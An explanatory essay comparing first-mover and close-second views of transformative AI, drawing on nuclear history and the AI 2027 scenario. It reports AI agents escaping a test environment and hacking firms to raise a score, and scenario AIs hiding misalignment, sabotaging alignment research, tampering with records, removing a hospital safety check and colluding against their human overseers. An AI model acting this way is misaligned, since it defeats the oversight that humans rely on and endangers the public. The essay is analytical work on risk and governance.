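# Being first to transformative AI, and the case for several competing developers

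## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards it, and people who study it disagree about how much it matters which company gets there first. Some think the first developer determines the outcome for everyone. Others think a rival a few months behind still makes the world much safer, and conclude that several well-resourced developers should keep competing.

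The disagreement affects current decisions. A funder who backs the company in second or third place adds a safeguard if close rivals help, and puts extra pressure on the leader if they don't. Staff have to decide whether to join such a company or leave it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on one Tuesday in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had by contrast joined Anthropic in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that only a company competing at the frontier can reduce AI risk in certain ways. (His wife cofounded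 Anthropic, and he has a large financial stake in it.) Regulators face firms that understand the technology better than they do, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that no predictable balance yet exists between those firms and the state.

### The terms

Authors in this field also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a human can, and superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans. The differences rarely matter much for the question of who is first. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives a plain example of transformative AI. In its economic model, AI can replace human labour at every task, so the number of workers no longer limits what an economy produces.

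The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given time, and any developer behind it is a follower. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If one company has a model in January that can find hidden flaws in widely used software, and its nearest rival has an equally good one in April, the lead is three months. A close second is a follower that is within months of the leader and has comparable resources.

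Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows an example scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three frontier companies go at full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe during it is 75 percent. The paper also runs its analysis with a 25 percent chance.

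How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast takeoff is. Suppose the leader and the follower both double their capability every $d$ months, and the lead is $L$ months. The leader's system is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the follower's. A three-month lead makes it about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but much of the dispute depends on the size of $L/d$.

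Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), though OpenAI intended the test to measure their skill.

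A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all others if it chooses to. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard of an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A developer would meet this standard if its AI could break into every competitor's data centres and erase their models before any competitor had a system good enough to prevent this, and if no government could stop it either. Lesser advantages can still be alarming. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company whose tools for cyberattack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's.

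In a race to the bottom, developers cut safety effort because being cautious would put them behind their rivals. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe one company spending less on safety, which lets it move faster and improves its expected place in the race. The others' expected places get worse, so they cut their own safety spending to recover. Everyone ends up in about the same place as before, but with riskier systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those firms pay for their safety failures. AI developers face weaker versions of all three.

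In a race to the top, rivals put more effort into safety because staff, customers or governments reward it. Time's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic pledged not to release systems above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections, and that its main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later published similar policies. The same policy has since become an example of competition weakening a safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if capabilities far outran safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

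Unilateral restraint, which Anthropic had promised, means that one developer slows down or withholds a system while its rivals stay free to continue. A common rule binds every leading developer at once. In its revised policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes at length, Anthropic gives the usual argument against acting alone, which is that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

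### The two theses

According to the first-mover thesis, once AI does the work of AI research, the developer with the best AI makes the fastest progress, and a lead of months grows into a gap that nobody can close. The leader can then make its position permanent, for instance by sabotaging its rivals' computers or persuading a government to ban them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) explains that, on this thesis, alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) has to work on the first attempt. A runner-up that would have aligned its own system can't make up for a misaligned first one, and if the first system is aligned, its values determine nearly everything afterwards. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, presents the military version of the thesis, predicting that superintelligence will give an advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons.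 *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that gradual progress can produce the same result as a sudden leap. Sytsma reaches a related conclusion about whole economies. Wide use of AI generates data and money, which the leader reinvests, and under some assumptions the follower never catches up, even if AI does not accelerate its own development. The first-mover thesis therefore implies that the outcome depends on who is ahead when takeoff begins, and that followers matter only through their effect on the leader.

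The close-second thesis holds that keeping a second and a third developer at the frontier is among the better safety investments available. It starts from the way technologies usually spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison got rich from "winning" electricity, but every developed country now has electric power. AI knowledge spreads too, and a Lawfare essay argues that competitors copy and reverse-engineer it so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. If the leader cannot pull away, a close second can do things that hardly anyone else can. Its staff have the expertise to recognise malpractice at the leader and a motive to expose it, and its AI is good enough to find and patch flaws that the leader's AI could exploit. If the first system is misaligned, that becomes a setback from which the next developer learns, and Karnofsky expects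 that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. Rivals also guard against dangers other than misalignment. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a lone organisation could lock in values that much of humanity rejects, that the struggle for control inside it would favour ruthless people, and that it would present a single target to attackers.

Both theses are conditional, and one condition they share is the size of $L/d$. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* holds that a runaway lead requires a doubling time much shorter than the distance to the nearest competitor, and leans weakly against expecting one. In January 2026, when the essay appeared, training a successor model took three to six months, so a company three months ahead would complete at most one cycle before its rival reached the same point. Building chips and power stations takes even longer.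 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, is more worried. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, she says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and she sees a good chance that such a gap becomes vast once AI matches human researchers. Nobody has yet observed a full takeoff, so neither estimate rests on direct evidence.

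These arguments also depend on the balance between attack and defence. If defence is at least as easy as attack, a majority of well-behaved AIs can contain a bad one. One misaligned system may be enough for disaster if attack is much easier, and each additional developer adds another chance of producing it. If attack is hard, even a long lead may not bring domination, which is why *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could subdue the losers.

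One objection applies to the close-second thesis alone, and it seems to me the most serious.

The protection that several competing developers offer depends on their systems failing independently. Developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, so several may share the same flaw, in which case having more developers adds little safety. Cotra also notes that misaligned AIs with different goals might still cooperate against the humans in charge.

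### Three separate questions

People often treat the dispute as a single question when it contains three.

It matters who reaches transformative AI first if developers differ in how much they invest in safety, how well they guard their models against theft, or what they would do with power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this kind of argument about countries. It argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on a new scale. Someone can accept all of this without having a view on how far ahead the better side should be.

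How far the leader is ahead of the runner-up affects how freely it can act, whoever the leader is. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) separates this from the question of who wins, but links the two by noting that the more likely a country is to win, the less intensely it needs to race. Speeding up early can therefore leave room to slow down later.

How many developers should there be? Their number doesn't determine how far apart they are or who holds power. Five companies can be spread over three years, and two can be a week apart. Market concentration depends on how few independent developers are at the frontier, while power concentration depends on how few people control the most capable AI and what it can do. If the leader among five companies keeps its best system for internal use, market concentration is moderate, but power concentration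 may be extreme. The proposed merger of Western efforts into a single project would raise market concentration to its maximum, but its effect on power concentration would depend on who oversaw the project and who could use its models.

### When a close second helps

Whether a close second helps depends heavily on what the leader would do with more time. One of the strategies in Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, has the leading company spend a lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment. A rival three weeks behind would make that plan impossible. A leader with no such intention would have wasted the months anyway, and there a capable rival may be the only outside check. Crossing the length of the lead with the leader's character gives four situations:

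| | Careful leader | Careless leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Long lead** | The leader can stop to test and repair its system before anyone overtakes it. | Nobody has AI good enough to check the leader or contain its mistakes. |
| **Short lead** | A close second does harm: the leader gives up safety work to stay in front. | A close second can help: it can expose the leader, defend others or offer a safer system, if its own AI is sound. |

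"Long" here means long compared with takeoff. In most industries a competitor nine months behind is close, but nine months is half of an 18-month takeoff, and the leader could do a great deal of safety work in that time. So a follower can meet the definition of a close second and still leave the leader time to be careful.

The table also simplifies by treating the leader's character as fixed. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner with a wide lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. Similarly, in the model in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover that they are close. A short lead can therefore make a careful leader careless. Rivalry does not always have this effect, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms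 that would both lose everything in a disaster. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up.

Four questions help to place any particular race in this picture, whether it happened, is happening or exists only in a model:

1. How long was the lead? Calendar time matters less than how much the technology changed before the follower arrived.
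2. What could the leader do with it? A leader may be able to dominate its rivals, or to spend the time on safety, or to do neither.
3. What did the followers add or prevent? A follower deserves credit only for what would not have happened without it.
4. Did rivals make the leader more careful or less? Promises are weak evidence here, and the better test is what the leader did when caution threatened its position.

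## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. No other country had one until the Soviet Union's test of 29 August 1949. Supporters of the first-mover thesis cite these four years because one state held a weapon that no other state could match. Supporters of the close-second thesis reply that the United States did not come to dominate its main rival despite its four-year lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing which nuclear policies plainly would not work for AI.

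### The lead and the stockpile

The American lead lasted 49 months, about as long as the country's science officials had expected. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research policy, advised that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The Soviet test still surprised most of American intelligence. Weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of it. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials did not want to believe that the monopoly was over.

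Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, but it would have taken them longer. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, explains that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. The project stayed small during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it the state's highest priority, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

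Espionage greatly helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists, under pressure to work quickly, copied the design. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that all the spies together saved about two years. Without them, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. But the stolen design did not supply the uranium or plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had first aimed to have a bomb in 1947, and trouble with plutonium production closed his first production reactor for a year.

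The American stockpile was small for most of the period. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for every year than the official count from the US Department of Energy.

| Year | Official count | Total yield, official (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

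The average bomb's yield changed little, from 20 kilotons in 1945 to about 25 in 1949. The United States used its lead to make more bombs, most of them in the last two years.

### The Baruch Plan

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have turned its monopoly into a permanent order. It could have threatened to destroy any rival programme, or given up its bombs in exchange for a world authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building them. Either might have led to what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. People proposed both at the time, and the American government tried a version of the second.

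In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced a generous first draft of the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials who oversaw it, proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The consultants wanted to spread these plants across several countries so that, if the agreement collapsed, no state would start far ahead.

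The United States sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal in June, and he made it much harsher. Under his version, no country could veto punishment for a violation, and punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would first have to open its resources to a survey, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn partway through, having given up little and learned a lot.

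Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the Security Council veto would stay. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan from going further.

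One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that its terms were unfair. Stalin could see that other members would outvote him, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in the leader's advantage. But better terms might have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that his crash programme to build a bomb was already under way when talks began. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The American administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Both countries continued their weapons programmes during the talks, so the United States never tested what a pause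 might have achieved.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that, for AI, a single powerful monopoly may be less feasible than partial, targeted controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch wanted, is an example of such controls.

### Threats of war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of using the monopoly as a threat, but scholars disagree about what he meant. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, in which the West should attack unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, answers that he supported a conditional threat meant to prevent war. The two readings are closer than they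 sound, since such a threat works only if the other side believes it. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996).

His reasoning depended on the lead being temporary. According to *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, a newspaper report of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in October 1947, he predicted that a war fought after Russia had a store of bombs would leave Western Europe as little more than a site for military outposts. For a threat to work, it had to come before then. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped create game theory, also favoured threatening or launching a first strike.

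### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

The United States may not have had enough bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggests that an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Neither claim can be tested. The second reader has the better case for 1946, when the United States had nine bombs, but the question is harder for 1949.

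The ratio $L/d$, the lead divided by the time the leader takes to double its capability, can overstate the leader's advantage, as it does here. The official stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months between 1945 and 1949, so the 49-month lead was worth more than six doublings. But the American advantage depended on having enough bombs to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union, and for most of the period the United States probably had too few.

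Politics also held the Americans back. They were tired of war and were sending their soldiers home, and Stalin knew it. Holloway describes a Soviet policy of refusing to look intimidated, based on the belief that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. In 1948 Stalin ordered the blockade of Berlin, which raised tension but stopped short of war, even though only the United States had the bomb. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had hoped to use the monopoly as leverage, but by the end of 1945 he had turned to negotiation because the bomb was not helping him.

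Even if the United States could have won, the costs of conquering the world by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large", according to Bostrom. He also gives more general reasons why people might not use a decisive strategic advantage. Governments rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of much more, and members of a group that seizes power have to fear that a smaller faction will then push them out.

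So the Soviet bomb probably prevented little between 1945 and 1949, because the United States was not about to attack. Its later effects were mixed. The American government responded by building faster. It developed the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952, and the world's stock of warheads passed 10,000 by 1959. Later, once each superpower could destroy the other, both found it in their interest to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only then. Russell seems to have changed his mind about preventive war only after learning that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb.

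### Bostrom's technology races

Bostrom places the atomic bomb among six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. His dates and approximate gaps are:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
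| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Zaidi and Dafoe count the more advanced Soviet test of November 1955 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which fits a gap of 36 months and would explain the apparent inconsistency in the fusion figures. The median gap is 20 months. Six cases from a single rivalry are a small sample, and the gaps vary so much that an average is a poor guide to the next one.

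Bostrom compares these gaps with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, a typical lead is long enough for the first project to finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on when progress speeds up. He imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower's AI begins to drive most of its own improvement. In this case a six-month lead could be decisive, although the American lead in the atomic bomb was about eight times as long and did not bring dominance.

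He also thinks that mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more closely than weapons do, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but the outside world did not know they were ahead. Academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The clearest difference between the two cases favours the first-mover thesis, because AI can speed up AI research while an atomic bomb cannot help to design a better one. The American lead therefore produced more weapons of a similar kind, and once the Soviet Union had caught up with the basic design, its bombs could do most of what the average American bomb could. By the time an AI follower reached the leader's old capability, the leader might be much further ahead than before.

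The small stockpile also makes 1945 a poor guide to AI. The United States needed years of industrial work to turn one working design into 170 bombs. A developer can copy a trained AI as many times as its computers allow, so the time between having the technology and having enough of it to matter could be far shorter. But in the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. He thinks others are more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than the firm is to seize theirs. The leader in 1945 was a state with its own army, whereas an AI company is subject to a government that could nationalise it.

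The United States was a war-weary democracy, so its restraint is weak evidence of how other leaders would act. A dictatorship might behave differently, and so might a misaligned AI, which might not share human caution or fear being overthrown from within. Domination could also become easier and less destructive. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other at the press of a button, without killing anyone, and observes that a first strike would then be much more tempting. This possibility supports the first-mover thesis, but only if AI can provide such an advantage.

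The openness of AI, however, could make a lead harder to keep. Governments controlled early nuclear technology and kept most of it secret, whereas private companies develop AI, and much of the science is public. Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. AI's effects may also arrive slowly. The Modern War Institute notes that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy. A similar delay with AI would give followers time to respond, which Japan did not have after the bombing of Hiroshima.

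Followers, however, must know they are behind before they can respond. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that an atomic bomb was possible, and Stalin ordered a crash programme within two weeks. An AI company that made a comparable advance could use it internally without announcing it.

The most serious difference for the close-second thesis is that a follower in AI may gain less security by catching up than the Soviet Union did. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can absorb an attack and still strike back. The Soviet Union did not need to match the American arsenal to be safe from it. AI has no obvious threshold of this kind, so a developer three months behind may be unable to deter the leader. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes that states instead deter one another from seizing AI supremacy by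 threatening to sabotage data centres. That would let a country check the leader without having equally good AI, but it would do much less for a company in second place, which could not lawfully carry out such a threat.

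## AI 2027: a lead of months that decides the outcome

Because AI can speed up its own development, supporters of the first-mover thesis think a lead of a few months might achieve what the four-year atomic monopoly did not. The most detailed account of how this could happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through two years of accelerating progress. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings: OpenBrain keeps racing in one and slows down in the other.

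In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave their best guess on the main points, such as timing and misalignment, and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story. A scenario is not evidence that events will follow it, but this one has numbers at almost every stage, so readers can check how much the outcome depends on the lead and how much on other assumptions.

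### How OpenBrain gets ahead

In late 2025 OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues express the resulting speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

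| Date | Newest model | Multiplier | The followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Several match OpenBrain's previous model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China is preparing to steal OpenBrain's model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | China has had Agent-2 since February |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | A spy still passes research secrets to Beijing |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | China is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
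| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | China is still two months behind |

The multipliers are much smaller than the growth in OpenBrain's workforce. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power and extra programming brings diminishing gains.

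OpenBrain's American rivals achieve little in this part of the story. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for internal use, and in July its rivals release systems nearly as capable as OpenBrain's were in January. They then ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support.

In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2 in under two hours, copying a small part of the model from each of about 25 servers. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main site from outside networks. The theft helps DeepCent close most of the gap with OpenBrain, but DeepCent has only half as much computing power and cannot keep up once both companies' AIs do the research. If OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

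### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader's research runs at ten times the old speed and its rival is three months behind. In those three months the leader makes thirty months of progress at the old speed. More generally, if $m$ is the multiplier and $L$ the lead in months, the distance between them is

$$G(t) = \int_{t-L}^{t} m(s)\,ds$$

which is simply $L \times m$ when the multiplier is constant. At the end of September 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. If the multipliers of 25 and 50 hold for the whole of August and September, it is missing 75 months of algorithmic progress at the old speed. In early 2027, when the multiplier was 3, a two-month lead was worth six.

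These figures are too high, because better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast, so a three-month lead is worth roughly fifteen months of progress at the usual rate, rather than thirty.

The time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position depends on the follower's own speed. A rival still working at the old pace would need thirty months to make thirty months of progress, but one that gets the same speed-up three months after the leader needs only three. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point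 three seconds after the first.

The gap between leader and follower shrinks when progress levels off. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halved every year under human researchers, and AI then makes this progress 100 times faster. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten halvings remain before research reaches hard limits, so the burst would last between 18 and 37 days. The follower would reach the same limits later and catch up, at least in algorithms. However, a leader three months ahead would finish its burst before the follower had started, and would have weeks to stop the follower from catching up.

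Leaks close the gap faster, as the theft of Agent-2 does in AI 2027. They help less when the follower lacks the computing power to run the stolen model at full scale.

The lead therefore decides the outcome only if the leader can do something irreversible before the follower arrives. OpenBrain and the American government never quite manage this. Their first cyberattacks fail. Officials ask the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres, but nobody carries it out. Even in early 2028, in the slower ending, American sabotage slows China's progress by only 40 percent. In both endings the stronger AI bargains with the weaker one instead of destroying it. AI 2027 does not show a leader crushing a close second, though people usually read it as a story about winning a race.

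### The ending in which OpenBrain races on

By September 2027 Agent-4 is misaligned and is hiding it. OpenBrain's researchers notice that its alignment work improves when they add random noise to the model, which suggests that it has been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it, but executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

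In the race ending, which *AI 2027* treats as more likely, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. In November China offers large concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" By 2029 AIs run the armed forces and most new industry on both sides, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

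In early 2028, DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing when almost no human does, which is one of the things supporters of the close-second thesis hope for. But it is also misaligned, and makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans on both sides. This is the strongest form of the objection about shared flaws, since DeepCent built its systems on a model it had copied from the leader. A follower with a different design and better alignment might have raised the alarm, but the scenario gives no reason to expect such a follower.

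Competition also makes OpenBrain less careful. The main argument against a pause, in September and again in October, is that DeepCent is close behind. Yet OpenBrain's lead is the same in the other ending, where the committee votes six to four to slow down because two of its ten members vote differently.

### Spending the lead on safety

In the slower ending, OpenBrain uses its two months to investigate. It brings in several dozen outside experts, which makes its alignment staff five times as strong, and stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating through a shared memory. The copies then give contradictory answers about their earlier research, which exposes their lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't plot without its overseers noticing.

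In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows its research by spending October training Safer-1, a model weaker than the Agent-4 it had in September. Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, while Agent-4 could have made it 70 times as fast by then. DeepCent catches up by December, so OpenBrain uses up its whole lead in about two months.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent, about five times DeepCent's, so it can use safer but less efficient methods and still regain the lead. By February 2028 its newest model has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's. Competitors are useful here as a reserve of hardware, a much smaller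 role than they have in the close-second thesis.

After the merger, the Oversight Committee that controls the AI has between ten and twenty members, half technology executives and half government officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the AI's written rules, and each can read what every other member asks the AI. The executives from the former rivals trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, so the committee keeps some of the scepticism that competition provided. But no independent American company still has comparable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually returns its power to elected institutions or keeps it for good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that even with up to five leading companies, about ten distinct AI minds would decide almost everything, because each company would run many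 copies of its few best AIs.

Faster research makes a lead more valuable, but less so for safety than for domination. At a research multiplier of 50, two months might produce more than eight years of algorithmic progress, but people could not do eight years' worth of checking in that time. AIs can write the code and run the experiments, while people still have to judge whether the results are genuine, because they cannot trust a possibly misaligned AI to do it. OpenBrain has only about ten experienced alignment researchers on its secret projects before it brings in outsiders.

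The happy ending therefore depends on alignment being fairly easy. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues tried for some time to write a realistic good ending in which two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but couldn't find one. In April 2028, when OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, some of its researchers beg for more time, and the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. A lead of this size is a poor thing to rely on if even Lifland and his colleagues could not make it look safe. Kokotajlo's group has since argued in *AI 2040: Plan A* for slowing development by agreement.

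### The same story with closer rivals

A second scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. Competition does harm at first. All three companies release their agents early because they need the revenue, and a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, killing four patients. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris, which markets itself as reliable, keeps its model's reasoning readable until doing so slows it down too much.

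When the warnings about Agent-4 reach the press, the other two companies merge, and the President orders their AI and Agent-4 to test each other. The rival AI becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Human experts find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The government still judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down. Shutting down the best model is easier when the country has another good one. The President then sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged rival.

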